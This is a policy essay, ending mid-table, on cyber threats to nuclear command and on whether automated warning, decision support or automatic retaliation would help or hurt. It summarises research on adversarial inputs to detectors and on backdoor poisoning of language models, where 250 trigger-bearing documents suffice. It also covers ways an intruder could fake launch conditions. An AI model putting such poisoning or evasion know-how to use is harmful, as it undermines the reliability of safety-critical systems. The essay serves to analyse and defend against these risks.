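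Defenders hold the source code and can search all of it without breaking in, which gives them an advantage, but they then have to repair what they find. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install a software patch within 21 days of its release, but that fully testing one could take months, because a bad patch in a missile or an aircraft might be catastrophic. Some deployed systems can receive updates only when they return to particular places. Once a flaw in a commercial product becomes public, a system that uses the product stays exposed until it is patched, and an attacker with a good model needs far less time than that to work out how to exploit the flaw.

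AI has probably helped attackers more than defenders when the target is a system already in service, at least where commercial software is involved. It could favour the defence in systems still being designed, because engineers can find flaws and fix them cheaply before anything leaves the factory. The late testing of the B-52 upgrades is unfortunate for that reason. Defenders who search harder will also find more flaws and suspicious code in their own nuclear systems, and in a crisis each discovery may raise Acton's question of whether somebody has already used it.

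### What evidence would settle the dispute

Much of the relevant evidence probably exists, but the public sees almost none of it. DOT&E sponsored classified assessments of NC3 in fiscal 2018, and its *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal 2019 records further special assessments. *10 U.S.C. § 499* requires American commanders to assess whether the nuclear command system could operate through a cyberattack by Russia, China or any other country that they consider a threat. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which concerns the aftermath of a nuclear attack, has not been released, even in redacted form.

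A government could disclose some test results without telling an enemy how to get in. It could say whether a skilled team, given months and starting from outside, had ever reached a live warning or command network, which would bear directly on the claim that isolation works. It could also say how long operators took to restore service after a simulated attack, because a two-minute outage from Acton's pause button would be a minor nuisance, but an hour-long one would be a grave danger. Testers could also feed false attack data into a copy of a processing centre and see whether officers with the raw sensor data recognised it as false, as they did in 1979.

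A count of past intrusions would also help. The law already distinguishes intrusions from lesser events. FindLaw's text of *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* defines an intrusion as an unauthorised and malicious incident that breaks the security of an NC3 system or leaves it in an insecure state. Even a total published ten years late would show whether intrusions happen never, rarely or every month. On the Pentagon's networks in general, DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2022 report that years of assessments supported the assumption that adversaries were already inside.

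A single break-in by a test team would refute the belief that nuclear command is out of hackers' reach. A long run of failed attempts would be weaker evidence that it is secure because, as DOT&E warned in 2019, the gap between its test teams and the hackers of hostile states was widening.

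## The case that cyber threats call for more automation

An intruder who blanked the warning screens or cut a radio link for ten minutes could use up all the time a president has to decide. People who want more automation in nuclear command usually argue from that shortage of time, or from the fear that an order will never get through. They make three arguments, which support different amounts of automation.

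The speed argument is that software can sort data and spot an intrusion faster than staff can, which leaves leaders more time to think. It supports automated sensing and decision support. The assurance argument is that retaliation must not depend on an order from leaders, because an attacker could cut them off from their forces. It supports predelegation or automatic launch. The deterrence argument is that an adversary who knows retaliation is automatic has nothing to gain by hacking the command system.

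Few people accept all three arguments. STRATCOM makes the speed argument but insists that a human must decide on any launch. The best-known American proposal for an automatic response hardly mentions hackers.

### Speed

General Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, made the speed argument to several audiences in late 2024. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) collects his remarks. In October, Cotton told an intelligence conference that STRATCOM was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to "complex, time-sensitive scenarios".

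If a president asks how the military could carry out a plan, STRATCOM may need a couple of hours to answer. In November Cotton said he wanted to cut that to a couple of minutes. He also wanted quicker reports on the state of his own forces and better use of reconnaissance data, and complained that without AI, terabytes of data would "hit the floor".

Cotton's example allows a couple of hours to draw up options, which is more time than missiles already in flight would leave. It must therefore come from a slower crisis, perhaps a conventional war in which a president is considering limited nuclear use. Faster planning would help more in such a crisis than during a missile attack, when the president would mostly choose from options that planners had prepared long before.

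In a March 2025 statement to the Senate, quoted at length in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), STRATCOM said it planned to use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and needed more data scientists to do so. It also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. Read literally, that promise covers missile warning as well as the launch order. But STRATCOM did not specify what the human must do, so an officer who only glances at a computer's conclusion before passing it on would also count as being in the loop.

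Cyber threats hardly figure in any of this. Cotton was worried about too much data and too little time, and both problems would exist without hacking. Two other officers addressed cyber threats more directly at an Air & Space Forces Association symposium in March 2025. One of them, Major General Ty Neuman, who headed planning at the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and silo missiles, discussed how a launch order would reach the crews. He said signals in a future network would travel in a hundred directions, some perhaps compromised, and no human operator could work out which route was safe. He wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure route.

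Neuman made the best cyber argument for automation of any of these officers. He identified a job that people may be unable to do at all, and the president would still decide whether to launch if software did it. For example, if an intruder had corrupted a satellite link, the software could send the president's order by landline or radio instead, and the launch crews would still check the order's codes against their own.

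Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force also mentioned briefly that AI could find trends in cybersecurity data and show leaders what adversaries were doing. Rose also wanted it to predict when equipment would need maintenance. Although Rose did not say so, fewer breakdowns would also leave officers with fewer failed components to mistake for sabotage in a crisis.

Civilian analysts make a similar case for missile warning, again with little reference to hacking. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that an AI model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse data more comprehensively, which might give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), expect well-designed AI to improve warning and make a country's retaliatory forces more resilient.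 Neither benefit requires letting a machine launch weapons. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, also thinks AI could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, but holds that responsible governments cannot hand a computer the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### How Perimeter reportedly works

Faster software is no help if the people it serves are dead or out of reach. Soviet designers took up that problem in the 1970s, because they feared that a sudden nuclear strike would kill the top commanders and paralyse the arsenal. Their answer was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how it works from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. By his account, a launch would go through five steps:

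1. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, sends a message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that normally stop lower commanders from firing missiles on their own. From then on the bunker can act without further orders.
2. Electronic devices in the bunker register whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
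3. If both have happened, the equipment puts together a launch order, complete with codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Special rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves.
5. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles below, which fire without any action by their local crews.

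The Soviet Union rehearsed this sequence on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them. The first, one of the broadcasting rockets, relayed a launch order to the second, a long-range missile that then flew from its silo in Kazakhstan to a test range in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the rockets could pass on an order. Outsiders know what happens inside the bunker only from interviews, so that part is much less certain.

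Accounts disagree mainly about whether anyone in the bunker can refuse to launch. Blair writes that a small team must be there to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else is automatic. In later accounts, the team decides whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, call the system semi-autonomous because, once it loses contact with the leadership, it transfers launch authority to a lower-level official in the bunker. In The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, officers also authorise the launch. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts three duty officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising an article in *Wired*, describes a single man with a launch button. In Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the missiles launch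 with no human decision once the sensors detect flashes and radioactivity.

Perimeter is a form of predelegation in which machines check the conditions if the people in the bunker have real authority, but it is automatic launch if they only turn switches. The version with a human decision has more support, but several of its sources trace back to one man, Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build the system and who, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, worried that talking about it put him at risk. The two versions may also differ less than they seem to, because if the mechanical procedures are really necessary, even a team without the authority to refuse could stop a launch by doing nothing.

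Nobody outside Russia can be sure what state Perimeter is in today. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". Both had a reason to say so whether or not it was true, since a working system would deter attacks better than a retired one. Some media reports claim that it now uses AI.

Perimeter was designed to respond to a nuclear attack on Moscow, not to hacking, and its logic covers a cyberattack only in part. If an intruder cut every link between the leaders and the bunker but no nuclear weapon exploded, the system would not fire, because its second condition is a nuclear explosion. Perimeter would matter only if the hacking accompanied a nuclear strike.

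The United States dealt with the same fear by relying on people. According to Blair, the predelegation of the 1950s continued in some form until at least the mid-1980s. It applied under almost the same conditions as Perimeter, when contact with the national leadership was lost and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair considered it an American doomsday machine that used less technology than Perimeter and let more people give the order, and he wanted the president to revoke it.

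### Lowther and McGiffin's "dead hand"

In August 2019 two American specialists in deterrence, Lowther and McGiffin, proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States consider something more automatic than either of these. They argue that new weapons leave a president less time to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles had already cut that to half an hour or less. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also worry that an enemy could destroy parts of the command system before the main attack with stealthy cruise missiles, which are hard to track because they fly low and take roundabout routes.

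The warning would be as short as six minutes only if the missile came from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near its target. At five times the speed of sound, the speed Lowther and McGiffin give, a missile covers roughly 340 miles in six minutes. A missile fired from Russian territory at Washington would take far longer.

Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president decide in advance which response should follow which kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the matching preapproved response, and direct the forces to carry it out. They stress that this would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch", because the system would assess the incoming threat itself.

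That difference makes the proposal riskier than Perimeter, which reportedly waits until bombs have gone off and contact with the leaders has been lost. The American system would in effect automate launch under attack, because it would respond to a warning, perhaps while the president was still alive and reachable.

Lowther and McGiffin are less committed to this idea than their title suggests, and present AI as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by moving missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could also station missiles close to its adversaries, who would then have as little time to respond as Americans do and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin find drawbacks in all four. They admit that an AI system could not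 learn nuclear war by practice, as a program learns the board game Go, and that a narrower system might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". They write that their main concern is the shrinking decision time, whichever option the country chooses.

Most of the responses were hostile. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". That October, Lowther (2019) replied in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the critics had attacked a straw man, and that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to draw attention to a neglected subject. He now used the milder-sounding phrase "artificial intelligence-informed" to describe the command system, but he still expected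 that governments might have to decide first and detect afterwards, and he did not withdraw the design. Field's summary exaggerates how sure Lowther and McGiffin were, but it fairly describes the system they outlined.

Lowther and McGiffin's argument depends on the threat from missiles and would be almost unchanged without cyber threats. In the August article, they mention cyberattack once in their own words, alongside electromagnetic pulse, as something the command system must survive. They also quote another researcher, Vincent Boulanin, who thought machine learning could help protect command networks from hackers. In October, Lowther included "cyber operations" in a list of dangers with hypersonic glide vehicles, electromagnetic pulse and stealthy cruise missiles.

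### Deterrence by automatic retaliation

The deterrence argument for automation is older than computer hacking. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped shape the theory of nuclear bargaining, imagined a "little black box" that would retaliate by itself. An article in War on the Rocks quotes his reasoning that the more automatic a response is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". With such a device, an opponent could no longer hope that a human leader would lose his nerve and fail to retaliate.

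Some invented figures show how this would apply to hacking. Suppose an attacker planning a nuclear strike believes it has a 60 per cent chance of silencing the victim's leaders by hacking their communications, and that the leaders will certainly retaliate if they can. The attacker then has a 60 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. If the victim also has a machine that fires when nuclear explosions coincide with silence from the leadership, and the machine works nine times in ten, the chance of escape falls to 6 per cent and the hack loses most of its value. This assumes the attacker cannot disable the machine through the same intrusion, which critics of automation dispute.

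Such a machine would fire only after nuclear explosions, so it would not deter someone who hacked a command system to spy on it or to cause confusion in a conventional war. A government could try to deter those hackers too by letting a cyberattack alone trigger a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz propose research into whether automation could make a threat to answer a major cyberattack with nuclear weapons more believable. Such a policy would be reckless, because the intruders might turn out to be teenagers, as they did in 1998.

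Schwartz and Horowitz, both political scientists, are mainly interested in a different kind of threat, a nuclear threat against a country that can strike back. Such a threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. They compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the risk of retaliation won't stop the computer from launching unless somebody programs it to take that risk into account.

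### The Estonia surveys

To test this idea, Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, humans keep control of the weapons, while in the other an AI system will launch them automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated one they have also confirmed that the system is on.

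Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the survey three times. In the first survey, they told people explicitly that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might allow a human to override it. Members of the public read one version of the story, chosen at random. Because the sample included so few members of Parliament (MPs), each MP read both versions, in random order.

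| Survey | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people readier to back down? | Did an accidental launch seem likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes; strong opposition to crossing the line was 20% instead of 10.9% | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No statistically significant difference | Yes |
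| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No; 39.1% against 38.5% | Yes; support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower | No statistically significant difference |

The averages for the MPs' beliefs come from an earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025). In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a summary of their results for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz give the effect on the public's belief as over 13 points, which may be the figure from the second survey.

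The public found the automated threat more believable both times, but only the first survey showed that it made them clearly readier to back down. The MPs were readier to back down even though they did not find the threat more believable, which does not fit the theory very well. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, because nobody can bargain with a computer, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when one was in charge and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, and nine points among 117 MPs is a difference of only about ten people. Even in the first survey, 42 to 47 per cent of the public supported crossing the line.

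The surveys also address the argument about hacking only indirectly. In their hypothetical scenario, Russia uses its automated system to protect a conquest, and no one hacks anything. The results give modest support to the idea that people take an automated threat more seriously, but they do not show that this would lead a government to give up an attack on an enemy's command system.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that NATO countries should avoid automatic launch because it could malfunction, be hacked or cause escalation, and because people tend to trust computers too much. They want governments to threaten sanctions against any state that builds such a system, negotiate a binding ban, and make their own retaliatory forces harder to destroy. They think a state might automate because it feared a strike on its leaders, a rapid conventional defeat, or losing a war already under way. They mention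 hacking only as a danger of automation.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the speed argument point out that a warning system can also make errors faster. Chatham House warns that an AI model might identify an attack when there is none. Officers would then have to spend the time they had saved on disproving the warning. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that officers might not try, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The next officer in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm. Designers also have no real nuclear attacks on which to train or test a model.

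The officers reply that a person will always make the decision, and Rose adds that robust testing and oversight can reduce the risks. This is a good answer for the planning tools that Cotton described, because a planner can examine and reject a bad option that the software suggests. The answer is weaker for missile warning, because the person deciding may have only a few minutes and no other source of information. Neuman wanted a human to make sure that the data was right, but he had just explained that a human could not tell which signals were compromised.

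The main danger of an automatic retaliation system is that it might launch when there has been no attack. RAND treats a false indication of attack by Perimeter as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war, alongside a false alarm from a warning system and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia. Yarynich, however, regarded Perimeter as insurance against hasty decisions by leaders acting on unverified information. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. He would not have to launch his missiles immediately for fear of losing the ability to retaliate.

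That is the best defence of Perimeter, and it may well be right about the incentives, but it works only for a system that waits for nuclear explosions. Lowther and McGiffin cannot use it because their system would respond to a warning. Lowther argues instead that critics expect AI to be perfect when people make mistakes out of stress, bias and groupthink. He writes that the world has avoided nuclear disaster through several layers of protection, and that an AI system would need layers too. In 1979 and 1980, however, the layers were largely officers who compared screens and telephoned one another. This took minutes, and Lowther and McGiffin's case rests on the claim that those minutes are disappearing.

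A state that wanted retaliation to be certain could also build forces and communications that would survive an attack, which is the first of Lowther and McGiffin's four options. They object that this would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. But an automatic launch would not save those people either, because launching American missiles does not stop incoming ones. At most it could prevent later strikes by destroying weapons that the enemy had not yet fired.

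Automatic retaliation can deter an adversary only if the adversary believes it is in place. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this is hard to achieve, because leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions and a claim to have done so sounds doubtful. A state could not prove the claim by publishing its software, since an enemy would search the code for weaknesses. If automated threats work, states also have an incentive to pretend they have such a system and avoid the risk of building it. The Soviet Union kept its system, Perimeter, secret. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States found out about it and then signalled that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If so, Perimeter had some effect without being announced, but only because American intelligence discovered it.

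Schwartz and Horowitz reply that an adversary does not need to be certain. A reasonable suspicion that the machine exists may be enough, and a state can strengthen it with a test or a public announcement that puts its leader's reputation at stake. The MPs' answers fit this reply, since the MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. But the story told them that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, while a government deciding whether to hack a rival's command system might have to guess.

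## The case that automation gives an attacker more to exploit

A government that automates part of its nuclear command to cope with hackers also gives them more software to attack. Security engineers call all the points where an attacker could enter or influence a system its attack surface, and new software nearly always enlarges it. Unal and Lewis warn that each new digital component in a nuclear weapons system may bring new "threat vectors", or ways in.

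An objection this general would apply to every computer the military has installed since SAGE, and few people want to go back to telephones and paper. How much the objection matters depends on what the new part does. If an intruder corrupts a program that sorts sensor data, it may hide an attack or produce a false warning of one, but officers still have a chance to notice, which they would not have if the corrupted program launched missiles.

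### More code, suppliers and links

An attacker can tamper with the new software's code, the chips it runs on, its updates or its data connections. Major General Neuman, for example, wanted routing software that would find the safest path for a launch order. It would need a connection to every path and reports on which ones an enemy had compromised. An intruder who falsified those reports could send the order down a line that no longer worked. Launch crews could still use their codes to detect a forged order, but the codes would not help if a real order never arrived.

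The United States also plans to connect nuclear command to much larger networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for joining the sensors and forces of all the services and using AI to organise and analyse the incoming data. Integrating NC3 is one of the strategy's five lines of effort. Companies including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Splunk are developing parts of the network, and a later version extends it to allies. The added risk depends on details that the Pentagon has not published. A link that only sends warning data out of the nuclear network would add little risk, but one that also brings data in would give an intruder in the conventional network a path to the nuclear one.

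Updates are a problem whether or not the military installs them. Unal and Lewis point out that defence contracts specify software and parts years ahead, so these may be obsolete or compromised by the time they enter service. In 2017 the press reported that Britain's newest aircraft carrier had a long-outdated version of Windows XP in its control room. The Ministry of Defence replied that its systems were up to date.

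Machine learning makes a warning system harder to protect from tampering. Engineers often have to retrain a model when its surroundings change, for instance when an adversary fields a new missile, and someone could tamper with each update. An engineer can find an altered rule by reading through a set of rules, but nobody can check the millions of numbers in a trained model that way.

### Crafted inputs

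An attacker can sometimes mislead a machine-learning program without breaking into it, by changing what its sensors pick up. The changes may be too small for a person to notice, because the attacker designs them to exploit patterns the program has learned.

Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, tested this on programs that find objects in infrared images. They scored each program from 0 to 100, with higher scores for finding more objects and reporting fewer that were not there. YOLO-v8, a widely used detection program, scored 81.6 on images from a collection of 4,200 street scenes. Blur and random noise reduced its score to between 52 and 63. Five kinds of change crafted to cause errors reduced it to between 8 and 13, although three of them changed no pixel's brightness by more than about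 3 per cent of the full range.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the program on crafted images and taught it which objects usually look hotter than others. It now scored between 67 and 71 under the same five attacks, but its score on the original images fell by about eight points. The defence helped much less against an attack designed for the physical world, in which patches alter how a pedestrian looks in infrared. That attack still succeeded about 66 per cent of the time.

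Defenders do better against attacks they already know about. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) presents a cheap attack that worked in physical tests and got past existing defences. A detector built to catch it scored up to 99 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. An attacker who had kept the method secret until a crisis would not have faced that detector.

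These numbers do not carry over to missile warning. According to Mishra and Reiner, today's warning systems use rule-based software, which has no learned patterns to exploit in this way. Zhao and colleagues also had access to the programs when they calculated their attacks, while a foreign intelligence service would first have to steal the warning software or build a good imitation. An attacker would struggle to put a patterned patch on a rocket plume that a satellite watches from tens of thousands of kilometres away. Altering the data after it left the sensor would be easier, though it would require a break-in. An intruder with that access could add false missiles to the data, but small crafted changes would be harder for an officer looking at the image to notice.

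The gap between accidental and deliberate interference does carry over. Blur and noise reduced the program's score by about a third at worst, while an opponent eliminated nearly all of it. If the military replaces its rules with machine learning, years of good performance against solar glare and aurora will be poor evidence of how the new program would perform against an enemy who had studied it. Mishra and Reiner themselves list resistance to such attacks among the unsolved engineering problems in military AI.

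### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means corrupting a machine-learning system's training data so that the system later errs in the way the attacker wants. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained 72 language models of different sizes from scratch and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

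The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar hidden behaviour.

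The trigger would make such an attack dangerous in a warning system. A poisoned program could pass every test for years and then fail to report missiles launched in a pattern known only to the attacker. Testers would be unlikely to try that pattern by chance.

But a warning program would learn from military data, unlike language models, which learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. To tamper with that data, an attacker would need an insider or a compromised supplier. One opening is the lack of real attacks to learn from. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for NTI based on interviews with 32 specialists, points out that a warning program would need synthetic data (artificial examples of an attack) instead. Whoever generated that data could decide what the program recognised as an attack. One of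 the specialists urged great care in developing and checking such data.

Souly and colleagues' result is more relevant to a planning or briefing tool built on a commercial language model than to a program that reads satellite data. Their figure of 250 can't be used to estimate how many false examples it would take to poison the satellite program. The researchers also poisoned models during fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adapts a finished model to a particular job, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. A military that adapted a commercial model for nuclear planning would have to trust its own contractors and everyone who had supplied the original developer.

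Shaw and colleagues suggest keeping a cryptographic record of exactly which data went into a model. The record would expose later tampering but would not help if the data was already false when someone recorded it.

### When one program combines the sensors

The American rule that satellites and radars must agree works because the two can fail separately. A program that merges their data may weaken the rule by relying much more on one than on the other, even if both sensors stay independent.

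Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs for self-driving cars that combine a camera with a radar, disturbing one sensor at a time while the other worked perfectly. Blurring the camera image, which an attacker can do by using sound to shake the camera's stabiliser, cut the accuracy of the two object-detection programs by 14 and 20 per cent at the weakest setting, and by about 25 per cent at the strongest. Removing 70 per cent of the radar's readings cut their accuracy by less than 3 per cent.

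Losing the radar data made little difference to the programs because they hardly used it. They mostly identified possible objects from the camera image, then kept only the radar readings that matched. A program that treated satellite and radar data in the same way would identify possible missiles from the satellite picture and discard any radar data that contradicted it. The radars would still be working, but if they showed no missiles, that would no longer count as evidence against a false attack in the satellite data.

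Nothing public suggests that NORAD's software does this, and designers can avoid it. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a program compare the sensors and give less weight to one that seems unreliable. For nuclear warning, showing officers the disagreement and letting them investigate would be safer still, since a mismatch between NORAD's processed data and the raw sensor data exposed the false attack of 1979. Zhou and colleagues did not test attacks on both sensors at once or on the software that combines them. An attack on that software is the bigger worry in nuclear command, where, as Schneider found, many sensors feed a few processing centres.

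Some specialists NTI interviewed proposed a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models would vote on whether an attack was real. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

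In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For almost every question, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others sometimes outvoted it. Programs that work from different physical signals should share fewer errors than these models did, but programs trained on the same synthetic attacks might not.

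### The person who might have caught the error

Every arrangement short of automatic launch relies on a person to notice when the machine is wrong, and automation bias makes that person less likely to notice. Unal and Lewis warn that over-reliance on an autonomous system may lead both operators and other machines to accept its data without question. For example, if a planning program treats the warning program's output as fact, a false report of an attack may reach the president as a finished set of response options without anyone having doubted it.

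Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment that compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and judge whether it is friendly or hostile. They then hear a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and can change their answer. Anyone who switches from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation has trusted the adviser too much.

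The evidence from such experiments is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired online workers, who have a reason to hurry, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task like their real work found a much weaker effect or none.

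Automation bias is probably weaker among warning officers than the best-known experiments suggest, because the officers are experts and have every reason to care about getting the answer right. But the officers of 1979 and 1980 had learned to distrust their computers, which produced odd signals every day. Officers who work with a program that is almost never wrong will get less practice in doubting it, and an attacker who corrupts the program will benefit from their trust in it.

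One strike in the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the campaign. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

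### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Shaw and colleagues began their study from the concern that keeping a human in the loop of nuclear decisions may be "necessary but insufficient", because an adversary can attack the information the human relies on. Several of their interviewees feared that a president might make "good decisions based on bad information".

The interviewees imagined a coordinated campaign that combined hacked sensors, poisoned data and false stories in the media. The attackers might try to provoke retaliation for an attack that had not happened. They might also make the president doubt a report of a real attack, or doubt that American forces were ready and loyal enough to respond. One interviewee pointed out that a president under time pressure chooses from a short list of prepared options, and an adversary might be able to predict the choice.

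Another was worried about briefings written by language models. A detailed, polished report normally shows that staff have worked on it and argued over it. A model can produce one instantly, so the president may wrongly assume that people have exercised judgement. Few presidents could tell the difference, since none will have faced a decision like this before and some may not even have rehearsed it.

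Shaw and colleagues report a range of opinions, not a consensus, and none of the interviewees had tested these attacks on a real decision. Many of the dangers would exist even if nuclear command used no AI. A faked video of a trusted adviser could reach a president through an ordinary phone. An adversary could buy data about missile crews from commercial brokers and use it to harass or distract them. One interviewee described "digital decimation", a campaign prepared over years that would reduce a country's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more. These dangers are good reasons to protect people better, but only the study's warnings about briefings and poisoned data count against automation.

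### Faking the conditions for a launch

An automatic launch system responds to signals, so an attacker who can produce the right signals can help set it off. Lost communications are a bad condition for such a system to rely on, because they are easier to fake than a missile attack and also happen by accident. In 2010, a hardware failure cut off communications with fifty missiles in Wyoming.

Nobody has proposed launching on a loss of communications alone. Perimeter reportedly also needs an activation message from the general staff and signs of nuclear explosions. Defenders of such a design can argue that an attacker would have to fake all the conditions at once, which is a strong argument if the conditions are independent. In practice they are not, because leaders would send the activation message in a crisis, when an attacker would be most likely to act. A hacker could then cut the links,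 leaving the explosion sensors as the only remaining safeguard against a launch.

Those sensors would be very hard to fool from outside without setting off a nuclear weapon, but an intruder inside the system might need to insert only a few false readings. If the same electronics register both the silence and the explosions, one intrusion could satisfy both conditions.

Adding more conditions would make a false launch less likely, but it would also make a real one easier for an attacker to stop. All the conditions must hold, so the attacker need only block one. A state planning a first strike could send the bunker false signals that the general staff was still in contact, and the machine would wait while the country was destroyed. This weakens the deterrence argument for automatic retaliation, which assumes that an attacker who silences the leaders will still trigger the machine. The designer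 has the same "always/never" problem as the designer of a lock on a warhead.

Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system would be easier to set off because it would respond to a warning, without requiring lost communications or explosions. An intruder would have to fake an attack that passed the program's tests. This might be easier than deceiving a room of officers, since the program would apply the same tests every time and an intruder with a copy could practise against it. The officers of 1980 disbelieved the false attack partly because the numbers on their screens followed no sensible pattern. A program would reject such a warning only if its designers had anticipated that kind of error.

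Predelegation has a similar weakness. If a commander is authorised to use nuclear weapons after losing contact with the president, a hacker who cuts the communication links has met part of the condition for using them. But the commander can try another telephone, ask a neighbouring base, or check whether Washington has been destroyed.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues more broadly for keeping people in the chain. In an army of people, a corrupted order doesn't automatically spread, because subordinates can question, delay or refuse it. Machines that carry out every order remove that obstacle, so whoever compromises the top of the network controls everything below it. Perimeter already works like this at its last stage, when the missiles fire without any action by their crews. American crews check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise,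 so they offer some protection but not much against a forged order with valid codes.

### Which levels the objections reach

| Objection | Automated sensing | Decision support | Predelegation | Automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More code, suppliers and links | Yes | Yes, especially with commercial products | Hardly | Yes |
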